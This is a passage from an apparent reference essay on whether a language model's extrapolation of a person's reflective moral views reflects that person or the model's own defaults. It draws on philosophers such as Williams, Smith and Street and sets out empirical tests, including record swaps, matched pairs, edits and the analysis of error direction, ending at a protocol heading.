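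The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a reason to think such an answer could misdescribe Ana. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), he imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. An older colleague can get George a job in a laboratory that researches them, and if George declines, a more zealous chemist will take it. If only the consequences count, George should probably accept. Williams objected that this treats George's opposition as one preference to be added to everyone else's, although George's life is partly built around it. He called the demand that George set it aside whenever the sum of preferences requires it "an attack on his integrity", by which he meant the connection between a person's actions and their convictions.

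In *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), Williams called the commitments that give a life much of its meaning *ground projects*. They need not be selfish, and most people have several connected ones. Ana's loan fund looks like one of hers. If a model weighs her refusal of interest only against the number of loans the fund could make, it treats the refusal as a view about how best to help people. But the refusal may be part of what she thinks it means to help people, and part of what she thinks she owes her grandmother. An extrapolation that starts from her values would then have to account for how the case for a 2% charge looks to someone who cares about those things.

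Williams was writing about what morality can demand of people, not about predicting what they would think. A wrong prediction doesn't attack Ana's integrity unless someone acts on it, and people do sometimes give up ground projects after thinking hard. His argument supports a narrower conclusion, that a model should predict Ana would give up her ground project only if it has a reason connected to her own values. If the only evidence of her view is one ambiguous remark, the view's rarity is a good reason to doubt that she holds it. Thirty years of interest-free loans remove that doubt, and rarity alone is weak evidence of whether she would change her mind.

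However, some unusual commitments rest on false beliefs, and a model that preserved them all would only be echoing the person. Suppose Ana refuses interest because she believes her bank pays it out of fines on its poorest customers. If the belief is false and she has no other reason, learning the truth should change her mind, as it would change Fred's choice of box. Williams accepted corrections of this kind. In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), he described someone who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin, and he concluded that this person has no reason to drink the petrol.

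Ground projects can rest on false beliefs too. Someone who has spent thirty years building a perpetual motion machine would presumably stop if they understood the physics, even if stopping was painful. But commitments often have more than one source. If Ana's record contains both the false belief about fines and the story of her grandmother's house, correcting the belief removes only one of her reasons. A model that predicts she would accept the 2% charge should therefore be able to identify either the belief that would change or an argument that would convince someone with her other values. A prediction based only on the claim that thoughtful people see nothing wrong with modest interest attributes somebody else's view to her.

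## When different people should reach the same answer

Perhaps all thoughtful people would come to accept modest interest. A model would then be right to predict that Ana would accept the 2% charge, and that everyone else would too. In some cases, predicting the same answer for different people is obviously correct. Anyone who checks a long multiplication carefully enough gets the same product, and nearly anyone who learns that a bottle contains petrol stops wanting to drink from it. Moral questions are harder, because philosophers disagree about whether reflection would lead people to the same answers.

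### Would fully rational people agree?

The philosopher Michael Smith gave the best-known modern argument that different people would reach the same answer. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he held that there are reasons to act only if all fully rational people would want the same things done in the same circumstances. A fully rational person has no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, and has reasoned their desires into a coherent set. *Ethics and the A Priori* (2004) explains why he required agreement. If fully rational people's desires differed, they would depend on what each person happened to want at the start, which he thought too arbitrary to justify anything.

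So this view predicts that Ana and Ben would give the same answer about breaking promises to the dead if they were fully rational, though not which answer. They might both end up at 2, or at 7, but at least one of them would have to change their answer a lot.

The view allows different advice for different people. Smith prefers beer to wine and treats that preference as part of his circumstances, so everyone can agree that a good wine bar gives a wine lover, but not Smith, a reason to visit. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, thinks this deals well with tastes but not with ideals, a distinction he takes from Allan Gibbard. Someone who dislikes spinach is happy to eat it if they come to like it, but someone who opposes cruelty wants not to be cruel even if they come to enjoy it. Full agreement would therefore require rational people to share all their ideals and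 to agree about which preferences are mere tastes.

The strong version of Smith's view is demanding. Ana may see her refusal of interest as an ideal for her own life without thinking that her neighbours are irrational to accept interest. On this view, she couldn't keep it as a purely personal ideal if she were fully rational. Either she would give it up, or it would turn out that reason requires it of everybody.

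Smith's evidence in 1994 was that moral argument tends to produce agreement, and that people have settled disputes that once looked hopeless. Sobel replies that much of this agreement has causes other than reason. People who come to agree often share a moral vocabulary and an upbringing, or defer to the same religious authority. Some arguments succeed because the speaker is persuasive, and others because the people who would object cannot. To show that reason itself produces agreement, one would need cases in which people from radically different cultures came to agree because of the facts and the logic.

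Leibo and colleagues think that societies contain conflicts no argument will resolve, and that societies survive by managing them. This makes everyday agreement look like weak evidence for Smith's claim, but it doesn't refute the claim, which is about fully rational people.

Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, now accepts that his argument failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names echo Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each examines the other's premises, finds grounds for rejecting them, and ends up with a consistent moral theory, but only one of them is a utilitarian. Smith can't say which of them reasoned badly without assuming the moral conclusion that their agreement was supposed to establish.

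Smith still defends a more limited convergence. He argues that an ideal agent reliably does what they have reason to do, but their desires today may conflict with their desires next year, and other people may interfere. Ideal agents would be most reliable if they all wanted everyone to have the ability to learn about the world and act on their desires, and if none of them wanted to interfere with anyone else's doing so. Smith concludes that all ideal agents have these two desires, to help and not to interfere, though they may otherwise live very differently.

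On this newer view, Ana and Ben would both give some weight to a neighbour who can't pay the rent, since losing a home limits what a person can do. But Smith admits that the weights are "extremely vague", and it is unclear whether breaking a promise to a dead person interferes with anyone, so Ana could stay near 2 and Ben near 8. Smith also postpones arguing that his account of an ideal agent is the best one available. A failed argument for full convergence doesn't show that people would diverge, but Smith, the best-known defender of full convergence, no longer gives a reason to expect a single answer to a question like this.

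### Answers that depend on where a person starts

In *Facts and Values* (1986), Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what they would want themselves to want if they looked at their actual situation with full, vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. His example in *Moral Realism* (1986) is Lonnie, a dehydrated tourist who feels ill and craves milk, which would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead. Because the informed Lonnie has the actual Lonnie's body and temperament, his advice is specific to Lonnie.

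A fully informed Ana might therefore want the actual Ana to go on keeping her promises, while a fully informed Ben might not want this for himself. But Railton ties moral rightness to what would be rational from a social point of view that counts everyone's interests equally, so it does not vary from person to person in this way. There could then be one correct answer about whether breaking promises to the dead is permissible, and Ana could know it without wanting to live by it. She might rate such promise-breaking at 7 in general and still drive to the grave every spring. Anyone who asks a model for her reflective view should specify whether they want her moral judgment or what she would value in her own life.

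Bernard Williams also ties the answer to the person, but he says more about how they could reach it. In *Internal and External Reasons*, the essay with the gin and petrol example, he argues that someone has a reason to act only if the action would serve something in their existing motivations, which include desires, loyalties, emotional reactions and long-term projects. Besides finding the means to an end, deliberation can show how to fit two aims together, or which of two conflicting aims matters more. Someone may also lose a desire by properly imagining what satisfying it would be like. An answer tied to Ana's starting point can therefore differ from her present views.

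Williams uses a character from Henry James to show what the theory rules out. Owen Wingrave comes from a family of soldiers, who insist he must join the army. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist. If his family says he has a reason to join anyway, Williams thinks their claim is false, incoherent, or a misleading way of saying something else, such as that it would be better if he joined.

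On this account, Ana and Ben would reach the same answer only if things each of them already cares about led there. Ana's loyalty to her grandmother and Ben's concern for his neighbour might both lead to a moderate view, but nothing guarantees it. It is also unclear exactly how far Ana's view could move, because Williams finds no fixed boundary between rational thought and "inspiration and conversion". He considers this vagueness a strength.

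### A coherent Caligula

Sharon Street accepts the most uncomfortable consequence of this approach. In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she imagines a Caligula who values torturing people for its own sake. He isn't wrong about any facts, and his values are fully consistent with one another. She thinks there are no facts about value beyond what follows from a person's own values, so she argues that he could reflect for as long as he liked without finding a mistake.

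She also warns that such characters are much stranger than they first appear. A real tyrant presumably also wants affection and loyalty, and his cruelty conflicts with both. The title refers to a similar puzzle by Derek Parfit about someone who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply to Street, explains that if this person starts to care once Tuesday arrives, their earlier and later selves conflict, because the earlier self schedules an agonising operation for Tuesday that the later self bitterly regrets. Working out how a person would live with a peculiar value may therefore show that the value is less coherent than it looked.

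On Street's view, Ana could stay at 2 and Ben at 8 without either making an error. The view also explains why the same answer can be right for nearly everyone on some questions. Nearly everyone who is tempted by cruelty also has some value or belief that opposes it, as Fred believed that hatred never justifies killing. A model can therefore reasonably predict that almost anyone would reject torture for fun, because their own values are enough to lead them to that answer. If someone's record showed no trace of such values, the accurate prediction would be that they would endorse the cruelty. Nobody would have to act on that prediction, since whether to help a person get what they would want is a separate question.

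### Doubts about full information

All these accounts rely on an idealised version of the person, and two critics doubt that this version could make the judgements the accounts require. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel asked how a single fully informed self could compare all the lives someone might lead. A written description of a life may leave out what it is like to live it. But if the informed self lives through each life in turn, the earlier ones change how it experiences the later ones. Some lives also depend on ignorance, so a self that remembers several other lives cannot experience what it is like to grow up Amish and know of nothing else.

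One could imagine an informed self that forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end. Sobel saw no reason to expect a mind with so many incompatible outlooks to have one settled way to rank them. This informed self might also view the actual person's narrow life much as we view life after a severe brain injury, and so be a poor adviser.

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati objects that the informed self may lack authority over the actual person. How someone takes in a fact depends on their character. A timid person and a bold one can read the same account of a sea voyage and learn different things about what it would be like. To appreciate every possible life, the informed self would need traits that the actual person lacks. The more of these traits it has, the more it resembles somebody else, and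 the less obvious it is why the actual person should defer to it.

Both objections matter when a model has a gap to fill. Ana's record contains some evidence about what she would think after a long conversation about her loan fund, but almost none about what a being who had lived a thousand lives would think. In the insurer's formula, n falls as the idealisation becomes more extreme, so the answer depends more on the starting assumption. A claim that "a fully informed Ana would see" something can therefore rest almost entirely on the model's defaults, even if her record is excellent.

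The natural reply is to idealise less. To reconsider the 2% charge, Ana needs to know whom the fund turns away and what happens to them, rather than what every life is like. Perhaps she also needs to hear from someone who shares her dislike of lenders but charges a small fee. She would still be recognisably herself when she judged. But if she doesn't have to know everything, someone has to decide which facts and arguments to include.

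### Who chooses the procedure

*Reasons for Action*, a survey article, lists six standards that philosophers have proposed, and several could give Ana different answers. Richard Brandt proposed "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly confronts the relevant facts. This might weaken her refusal to accept interest if an old grief is all that sustains it. Williams's standard is faultless deliberation from existing motivations. It might preserve her refusal, because loyalty to her grandmother is one of those motivations. John McDowell's standard is ideal virtue, and a model would first have to judge whether a virtuous person accepts interest in order to apply it.

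The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that nothing outside the person makes one procedure correct. Information doesn't settle what to do when two things that someone values for their own sake conflict. The order in which a person learns things may also change the values they end up with. In one of his examples, a novel contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist might call the novel brainwashing but, after reading it, would call it an insight. It is unclear whether the ideal version of this altruist is one who has read it.

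Carlsmith points out that letting the person choose the procedure helps only partly. Ana might be as torn about how to reflect as she is about interest, or she might choose a method she would regret. Asking which procedure her idealised self would choose is circular, because someone must already have decided how to idealise her. Her idealised self's approval is also too easy a test to pass, because a person brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might well approve of the brainwashing.

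Suppose, with invented figures again, that Ana would move from 2 to 3 on the promise question if she first reread her grandmother's letters, and from 2 to 6 if she first met the people who would benefit from her breaking the promise. Whoever chooses which she does first largely decides her answer. In the trustee experiment, the researchers at least wrote their choice into the prompt, where readers can object to it. If someone asks a model only what Ana would think "on reflection", the choice is left to the model. It can then produce a 6 by describing only meetings with people in need, without stating a moral opinion or mentioning that starting with the letters would have produced a 3.

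Even with these objections, some answers are better than others. Carlsmith allows that people may have to tolerate a good deal of indeterminacy, but he thinks it unlikely that many plausible versions of a person would devote themselves to eating bricks. If every reasonable procedure puts Ana somewhere between 2 and 6, then a model that gives her a 9 is wrong, even though no single number is right. To be accurate, the model would report the range and what raises or lowers the answer within it. If the range runs from 2 to 9, her values don't settle the question yet. Carlsmith concludes that a person has to choose how much authority to give any hypothetical self. On that view, a model can describe the selves Ana might become, but she has to make that choice herself.

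### A route from the person's own views

Smith and Williams disagree, but they share an assumption. The philosopher Lillehammer observes that the theories that tie reasons to a person's motivations, among which he counts Smith's, all require a sound route of deliberation that depends partly on the person's present desires. The theories differ over what makes a route sound and whether all the routes lead to the same answer. So one can ask a model for a route without first deciding which theory is true.

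This suggests a criterion with two conditions for calling an extrapolation a person's own:

- **There is a route.** The answer follows from the person's present views by steps that would move that person. A step might correct a false belief, present an argument whose premises they accept, or settle a conflict between two of their values in a way they would endorse.
- **The route responds to changes.** If the person had lacked a view that one of the steps relies on, the extrapolation would have been different. Either the answer would have changed, or another route would have had to support it.

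The second condition allows different people to reach the same answer. Suppose Ana and Ben really would both end up at 7, but for different reasons. Ana might get there by remembering that she admired her grandmother for breaking a promise to a dying aunt in order to feed a child. Ben might come down from 8 because he notices that he has never opened the letters his uncle asked him to burn, and realises that he does feel bound by some promises to the dead. Without the story about the aunt, Ana's reasoning fails, and the model should find another route to 7 or lower its estimate. If the model instead gives both of them the same paragraph about how the living can suffer and the dead cannot, it has given no evidence that either would accept that argument.

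Identical answers alone don't show that people's values converge. Sobel's standard for human history also applies here, so agreement supports convergence only if it arose for the right reasons among people who started far apart. A thousand extrapolations from one model may all start from the same default, and different companies' models may share that default.

A convergence theorist could object that only correctness matters. If every fully rational person would say 7, then 7 is the right answer for Ana however the model arrived at it. We accept a correct sum from a calculator even though it has no information about its owner. On this view, the criterion would reject true answers just because nobody had written out the steps.

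The comparison with the calculator is fair where the steps are easy to supply. Almost everyone accepts the rules of arithmetic, so sound reasoning can take Ana from her views to the right sum, whether or not anyone writes it down. The same is true of plain facts and of the wrongness of torture for fun. Breaking promises to the dead is different because, judging by her record, Ana would probably reject a premise the model relies on. A theorist like Smith can't ignore whether sound reasoning could lead her to the model's answer, because in his theory an answer is correct because fully rational people would all reach it. If no sound reasoning could take Ana from her present views to 7, then not all fully rational people would reach 7, and by his 1994 standard it wouldn't be the correct answer.

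Other philosophers think that moral truths hold regardless of what anyone would conclude, and they can consistently say that 7 is correct even if Ana could never reach it. But then 7 is an answer about promises, not about what Ana would value, and the model should present it that way. Even someone who believes in such truths should care how Ana would reach the answer when the claim is about her. Williams notes that Owen Wingrave's family might persuade him with moving rhetoric, and that this would not satisfy a philosopher who thinks Owen had a reason to enlist all along. That philosopher needs Owen to come to believe he has a reason by thinking about the matter correctly.

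One drawback of this criterion is that it misses the changes of mind people sometimes have that nobody could have traced from their earlier views. Statistics might predict some of these changes. If most people who ran interest-free funds for thirty years eventually began to charge interest, that would be a reason to expect Ana to do so too, even if nobody could say what would persuade her. A model could report this as a prediction about people in her position, but the prediction would not be based on anything in her values.

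A language model can also argue persuasively for almost any conclusion, including one it would have recommended to anyone, so the second condition matters more than the first in practice. If a model cites the loss of her grandmother's house in arguing for the 2% charge, a reader can't easily tell whether that story affected the answer, but can find out by removing it from the record and asking the model again.

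## Tests that compare extrapolations across contrasting people

Removing one story from Ana's record shows whether that story affected her answer. Testing whether a model's extrapolations depend on the person at all requires comparing its extrapolations for different people. In the early 1950s, psychologists tried something similar to measure how well people understand one another. They had a judge predict how someone else would fill in a questionnaire, and took a good score as a sign of empathy. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, showed that a judge could earn a good score without knowing anything about the person.

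### Good scores without knowledge of the person

Cronbach squared the gap between each prediction and the actual answer, then added up the results over many people and questions. The total divides exactly into four parts:

- **Elevation** is whether the judge's predictions are too high or too low overall.
- **Differential elevation** is whether the judge can tell which people give higher answers in general.
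- **Stereotype accuracy** is whether the judge knows which questions get higher answers from people in general.
- **Differential accuracy** is whether the judge knows how a particular person departs from the average on a particular question, after allowing for that person's overall level.

A judge can do well on elevation and stereotype accuracy without having met anyone in the study. Cronbach illustrated this with eight applicants for interviewing jobs, who interviewed one another and then predicted one another's answers to questions such as how much at ease they had felt. Their predictions of which questions would get higher answers correlated with the actual answers at about 0.7 on average. Their predictions of how people would differ from one another had mostly positive but low correlations. Cronbach said that eight people are too few to generalise from.

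A judge can also do well by assuming that other people are like the judge, which works whenever the judge is typical. One study had reported that people who were good at judging others were also easy for others to judge. Cronbach pointed out that typical people would appear to have both qualities even if nobody in the study had ever met. A model that substitutes its own default is like a judge who assumes others are similar. If the default is close to popular opinion, the model will seem perceptive about most people, and its error about Ana will look like an occasional miss.

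Even real insight into individuals doesn't guarantee a better score. On a single question, the part of the average squared error that comes from judging individuals is:

error = s² + t² − 2rst

Here t is the standard deviation of people's real differences from the average, s is the standard deviation of the differences the judge predicts, and r is the correlation between the two. Suppose t is 1 and r is 0.4, so the judge has some insight. If the judge predicts differences as large as the real ones (s = 1), the error is 1.2. A judge who gives everyone the same answer (s = 0) has an error of only 1. The first judge does best by predicting much smaller differences (s = 0.4), which reduces the error to 0.84. An ideal predictor's answers follow this rule. Cronbach concluded from it that a teacher who knows little about individual pupils should teach them all in much the same way.

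A model that gives Ana and Ben nearly the same answer might not be using their records, or it might sensibly be giving them little weight because they are weak evidence. A single accuracy score can't distinguish these two cases. Cronbach recommended measuring the components of accuracy separately and using only the correlations to study sensitivity to individuals.

### Normative and distinctive accuracy

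Psychologists later simplified this into two kinds of accuracy. In *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?*, Tissera, Lydon and Human (2022) explain them with a perceiver called Paige and a man called Tyler. **Normative accuracy** is how well Paige sees the ways Tyler resembles the average person, and **distinctive accuracy** is how well she sees the ways he differs. If she correctly says that he is more friendly than careless, she may be relying only on her knowledge that most people are.

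To separate the two, researchers subtract the average answer to each question from both the prediction and the person's real answer. Suppose people rate how permissible four acts are, and the averages are 9 for a white lie about a gift, 7 for missing a party you promised to attend because a neighbour needs help, 5 for breaking a promise to someone who has died, and 2 for reading a friend's diary. Ana's answers are 9, 8, 2 and 1. A model that predicts the four averages for her appears accurate, because its predictions have a correlation of 0.93 with her real answers. After the subtraction, Ana's answers become 0, +1, −3 and −1, while the model's are all 0, so its predictions contain no information about how she differs from the average.

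People usually show less distinctive accuracy than normative accuracy. The average profile is also flattering, because people report more good traits than bad ones, so a model that describes everyone kindly would gain normative accuracy. The two kinds of accuracy can move in opposite directions. *The Cost of Forming More Accurate Impressions* describes a theory that predicts that people who try harder to be accurate will see more of what is distinctive about someone and less of what is average. An overall accuracy score could then stay the same while understanding of the individual improved.

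However, subtracting the average doesn't remove a default that differs from the average. If a model gives everybody a 7 on the promise question, the subtraction leaves +2. Ben's real answer is 3 above the average, so his +2 looks like a prediction based on something distinctive about him. Only the comparison with Ana, who also gets +2, shows that it isn't.

### Removing the record

The easiest comparison is between a model's answer with a person's record and its answer without it. The difference shows how much the record changed the answer. If Ana gets a 7 either way, her record had no visible effect on the rating.

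This comparison can mislead in two ways. A record can change a model's answers without improving them, as happened when GPT-5.4 was given people's attitudes before predicting which lives they would prefer. An unchanged answer may also be correct, since the model should predict 7 for someone whose real answer is 7, with or without a record.

A model's own view can differ from its guess about people in general, so it is best to ask for both when there is no record of the person. If other people's real answers are available, their average is a third useful baseline, and Zhang and Ma compare digital twins with a baseline of this kind. A twin that predicts a person's answers no better than the average answer to each question has shown no useful knowledge of that person.

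### Swapping one record for another

In a swap test, the model still receives a record of the usual kind, so any change in its output must come from the record's contents. But Ben's record differs from Ana's in subject matter, vocabulary and length as well as in values, and any of these differences could change the output.

*Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it matters whose history a model is given. In the main task, a small language model sorted news articles into 15 categories, using six earlier articles from the same user's history. The researchers kept the model fixed and trained an add-on that compressed each history into a form the model could use. They tested this setup on 1,605 articles from 323 users, replacing each user's history with others that resembled it to different degrees.

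A similar user was another real person whose articles resembled the user's. The researchers also built synthetic histories from several other people's articles, chosen so that the set as a whole resembled the original even more closely. In the closest match, each article was also in the same category as the one it replaced.

With the user's own history, the model was right 79.4% of the time. The table shows how much accuracy fell with each alternative.

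| What replaced the user's own history | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| A random user's history | 10.1 |
| Nothing, using the same trained model | 4.8 |
| A similar user's history | 3.6 |
| Nothing, using a model trained without histories | 2.3 |
| A synthetic history matched on similarity | 1.2 |
| A synthetic history matched on similarity and category labels | 0.9 |

The random swap produced a 10.1-point difference, but only 0.9 points remained when the replacement history covered similar subjects. The random swap alone would have suggested that the model relied heavily on knowing the user. Even the remaining 0.9 points may not be a real difference, because one way of calculating the uncertainty gives a range of 0.1 to 1.8 and another gives −0.3 to 2.1, which includes zero.

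The category labels alone explain most of the random-swap result. When the model received only the six labels from the user's own history, without any article text, it was 8.7 points more accurate than when it received a random user's labels. That is 86% of the effect of swapping the full histories. The user's own history helped mainly when it contained an article in the same category as the new one. Compared with removing the history, including it raised accuracy by 9.7 points in those cases and lowered it by 0.7 points in the rest.

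The model did worse with a random history than with none, so much of the loss from the swap came from misleading the model rather than from withholding information about the user. Removing the history also overstated its value, because a model trained with histories does badly without one. The loss was 4.8 points when that model's history was removed, but only 2.3 when the comparison was with a model that had never used histories. A digital twin asked to answer from an empty profile might be at a similar disadvantage.

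Most of the users in the main test had also appeared in training. To see whether this mattered, Romanova and colleagues trained new models on half the users and tested them on both halves. For users seen in training, the models did 3.2 points better with the user's own history than with a similar user's. For unseen users the advantage was 0.65 points, with an uncertainty range from −1.1 to 2.2, so it is unclear whether there was an advantage at all. Swapping in a random user's history still lowered performance by 7.9 points for unseen users, which on its own would have looked like strong evidence of personalisation.

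The models may partly have learned to recognise users by their histories. In another experiment, the researchers permanently replaced each user's history with that of one similar user and trained models on these replacements. These models were right 78.9% of the time, almost as often as those trained on the correct histories. Their accuracy fell to 76.1% when they received the users' real histories. The models could have used the wrong history to identify each user, though they might instead have learned something from the other user's subjects.

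The evidence is limited to short histories and small models. In a pilot on movie tagging with unseen users, any history was better than none, but a user's own history worked no better than another user's. Swapping histories made almost no difference on four other tasks, so those tasks showed no effect to explain.

None of these tasks was moral, and sorting news is very different from working out what Ana would think about a promise. The lesson about topics still applies, because it is about how to make the comparison, whatever the task. Suppose a researcher replaces Ana's record, which includes grave visits and remarks about promises, with one from someone who talks about football and a new kitchen. The model's answer about promises may change simply because the new record doesn't mention any. A fair swap would use another record about promises, graves and family, from someone with different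 views. Ben's comes close, since it also concerns a promise to a dead relative.

Matching records by topic can remove evidence about someone's values, though, because people who often talk about promises may care about them more than others do. So if a person's own record outperforms another record on the same topics, that is strong evidence that the extrapolation is person-specific, while a tie is weaker evidence that it isn't.

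### Swaps where persuasion is the task

*PRIME* (Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang, 2025) studied a task closer to the one in this reference. On the Reddit forum Change My View, people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their mind. The model had to pick the reply that had persuaded a particular poster from among dozens of others. This resembles looking for an argument that would change Ana's mind, and the correct answer is known. The test covered 133 posts by 41 people.

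The researchers replaced both each poster's written profile and the model weights they had trained on that poster's history with those of other people. Performance was best with the poster's own profile, worst with the most similar person's, and in between with those of less similar people. In the news result, by contrast, performance fell least with similar histories.

Zhang and colleagues think that people who discuss the same subjects can still find different arguments convincing. A similar person's profile would then lead the model to apply the wrong preferences confidently, whereas with an irrelevant profile it would rely on general knowledge. If so, the model had learned something about individuals that their topics don't reveal. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it separately, and with only 41 people, some unusual pairings could have produced the pattern.

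Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is Personal*, replaced users' records with other people's on six tasks, including rating products and writing headlines. They set the quality of the output with a user's own records at 100. Quality fell to 99.1 with records that other users had produced in similar contexts, to 98.5 with random users' records, and to 98.0 when they swapped the whole profile.

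The differences were clearer when the researchers calculated how much each profile raised the probability that the model gave to the user's real output. On a logarithmic scale, the gain per token (a word or part of a word) was 0.041 with the user's own records, 0.024 with the matched records of others and 0.005 with a whole-profile swap. More than half of the gain therefore remained when the records belonged to someone else, probably because they were still useful examples of the task, but the rest depended on the user. When a model's rating stays at 7 after a swap, the probabilities behind it may have changed, so it is worth checking those too.

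### Pairs who differ on one commitment

A swap between people who differ in many ways can't rule out stereotyping. If Ana is seventy and religious and Ben is thirty and not religious, a model could give them different answers based on those facts alone. A better test compares Ana with someone like Clara, an invented woman of the same age, church, income and politics who thinks promises end when the person who received them dies. A model that stereotypes would give Ana and Clara the same answer, so any reliable difference must come from something else in their records.

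No one seems to have published a test of this kind on extrapolated values. The closest experiment may be *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025), which had models choose whose lives a self-driving car should save. It compared opposing personas with each other and with a baseline with no persona. GPT-4o's baseline preference about social status matched people's, but telling GPT-4o it was progressive reversed this preference. However, the personas differed by a group label, which a matched pair should hold constant.

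The question put to a matched pair must be relevant to the commitment but not already answered by it. If Clara has said that promises to the dead expire, asking whether she would break one only tests whether the model can repeat what she said. A better question is whether a museum should honour a donor's century-old request never to move a painting.

The test should also include questions for which the model should give the same answer for Ana and Clara. Cronbach described how judges have an "implicit theory of personality", a set of beliefs about which traits go together. In a study he cites, judges expected two features of a patient's vocabulary test to go together. They did well on patients who fit this expectation but couldn't be right about both features for those who didn't. A model with such a theory might infer from Clara's view of promises that she is also relaxed about lying. The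 resulting difference between her and Ana would look person-specific, although nothing in Clara's record supports it.

### Editing one fact

Real people always differ in more than one respect, so a researcher can isolate one detail by editing a single person's record. For example, the researcher can delete the story of the lender who took Ana's grandmother's house, or rewrite it so that the lender let the family stay. If the model's answer about the 2% charge changes, the story must have affected it, unless the change in wording alone did.

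*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that retelling moral disputes in the third person instead of the first reversed models' verdicts 27.3% of the time. Every edit therefore needs a placebo, which changes the wording by about as much but keeps the meaning. If deleting the house story changes the answer in 30% of runs and rephrasing it does so in 27%, the story's content has had little effect.

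An edit can also fail to change an answer that does depend on the person. Ana's refusal of interest is evident from her savings account and her thirty years of free loans, so a model might predict it correctly with or without the house. In the news experiment, replacing one or two of the six articles changed accuracy by at most 0.52 points, even when the replacements came from a random user, but replacing all six lowered it by 10.1 points. One can check for such dependence by deleting related facts together.

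Editing a person's record shows how sensitive the model's answer is to that record, but not whether the answer is accurate, because there is no real person with the edited record whose view we could compare with the answer. Researchers should also write down in advance which way the answer should move, because almost any change can seem reasonable once the model has explained it.

### Matching extrapolations to people

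The tests so far compare ratings, but an extrapolation usually comes with reasons too. In blind matching, a reader gets Ana's and Clara's records and the two extrapolations with the names removed, then decides which extrapolation belongs to whom. Guessing would be right half the time, so a reader who does much better has found something in the text that fits one person rather than the other. This test also seems to be untried for reflective values.

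Superficial personal details can let a reader match an extrapolation to the right person even when its conclusion is generic. For example, a model could mention a grave in Ana's extrapolation but give her the same conclusion it gives everyone. So the reader should first match the full texts, then match versions that contain only the conclusion and the general reasons for it. If success falls from 95% to 50%, the personal details had no connection with the conclusion.

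Asking people whether an extrapolation feels like theirs isn't enough. In an experiment reported in *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl, 2025), 72.4% of people who used a generic assistant thought it was tailored to their preferences, compared with about 90% of those whose assistant had information about them.

Outside readers can make a related mistake. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), evaluators who hadn't seen a user's profile preferred a response written without it to one written with it 62.5% of the time, compared with 54.8% for those who had seen it. Showing evaluators a scrambled profile produced 43% of this shift, so having any profile to read made the personalised response seem somewhat better. Asking readers to choose between two extrapolations for the same record avoids some of this problem, because they see the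 record whichever one they choose.

### The direction of the errors

Swapping or editing a record shows how much it affects the answer, but not where the rest of the answer comes from. In the earlier calculation, where the model gives the record half the weight, replacing Ana's record with Ben's changes the estimate by 3 points whether the model starts from the population average of 5 or from its own default of 7. So the swap test can't distinguish honest uncertainty from partial substitution.

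The direction of the errors can show whether the model is filling in its own defaults, provided that each person's true answer is known. The calculation assumes that Ana's true answer is 2 and Ben's is 8, as their records suggest. How one might obtain true answers in practice is a separate problem.

| Person | True answer | Error when pulled to the average (5) | Error when pulled to the default (7) |
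|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | +1.5 | +2.5 |
| Ben | 8 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Mean error | | 0 | +1.0 |

When a model fills gaps in two contrasting people's values with its own moral defaults, the average of its errors points toward those defaults. Uncertainty alone would instead move its estimates for both people toward the middle, so the errors would cancel.

Ana's error of +1.5 also brings her closer to the default, though the model that made it was only moving her toward the average. Counting how many people moved toward the default would therefore indicate substitution where there is none. One should instead count an error as positive if it points in the direction from the population average to the default, then take the mean over everyone.

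People whose views lie between the average and the default are especially informative. Suppose Dan's true answer is 6. A pull toward the average gives him 5.5, and a pull toward the default gives him 6.5, so the two explanations predict errors in opposite directions. For Ana and Ben, the errors the two explanations predict differ only in size.

With enough people, one can estimate the starting assumption itself. If w is the weight on the record, and the record is on average a fair guide to the person, the expected error is:

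error = (1 − w) × (starting assumption − true answer)

Plotted against the true answers, the errors fall on a straight line that slopes downward and crosses zero where the true answer equals the model's starting assumption. When the model starts from its default, the line through Ana's error of +2.5 and Ben's of −0.5 crosses zero at 7. When it starts from the average, their errors are +1.5 and −1.5, and the line crosses at 5. The crossing point therefore identifies the starting assumption, and a steeper slope means the model gives that assumption more weight.

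Under honest uncertainty, the mean error should be zero only if the people tested are typical of the population, but the crossing point doesn't depend on this. Random error in the measured "true" answers moves the crossing point toward the population average, which makes substitution look milder than it is. A model that mistakenly estimates that the average person would say 7, without substituting its own view, would also produce a line that crosses at 7. Researchers can rule this out by using questions on which the model's own view differs from its estimate of the average person's.

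If the model consistently misread the evidence, for example by treating every grave visit as a sign of guilt, its errors would also shift toward the default. The model's moral views would still enter the person's answer, but through its interpretation of the record rather than by filling a gap.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) examined the direction of errors for countries rather than individuals. Three models responded to personal dilemmas from people in ten countries, and the researchers compared 840 responses with World Values Survey data. The responses were more individualist than the survey answers by an average of 0.76 points, and the gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. The responses for Japan were less individualist than the survey answers, by 0.43 points.

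An individualist default could explain the average and the Nigerian result, but not the Japanese one. The researchers attribute the Japanese result to an outdated stereotype of Japan as traditional, so the direction of errors can also help separate stereotyping from substitution. However, the study compared the values expressed in advice with a nation's survey answers, and good advice need not match the average citizen's values.

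### A protocol

The tests have different weaknesses, so they work best together. Someone with access to a model and a group of volunteers could combine them as follows:

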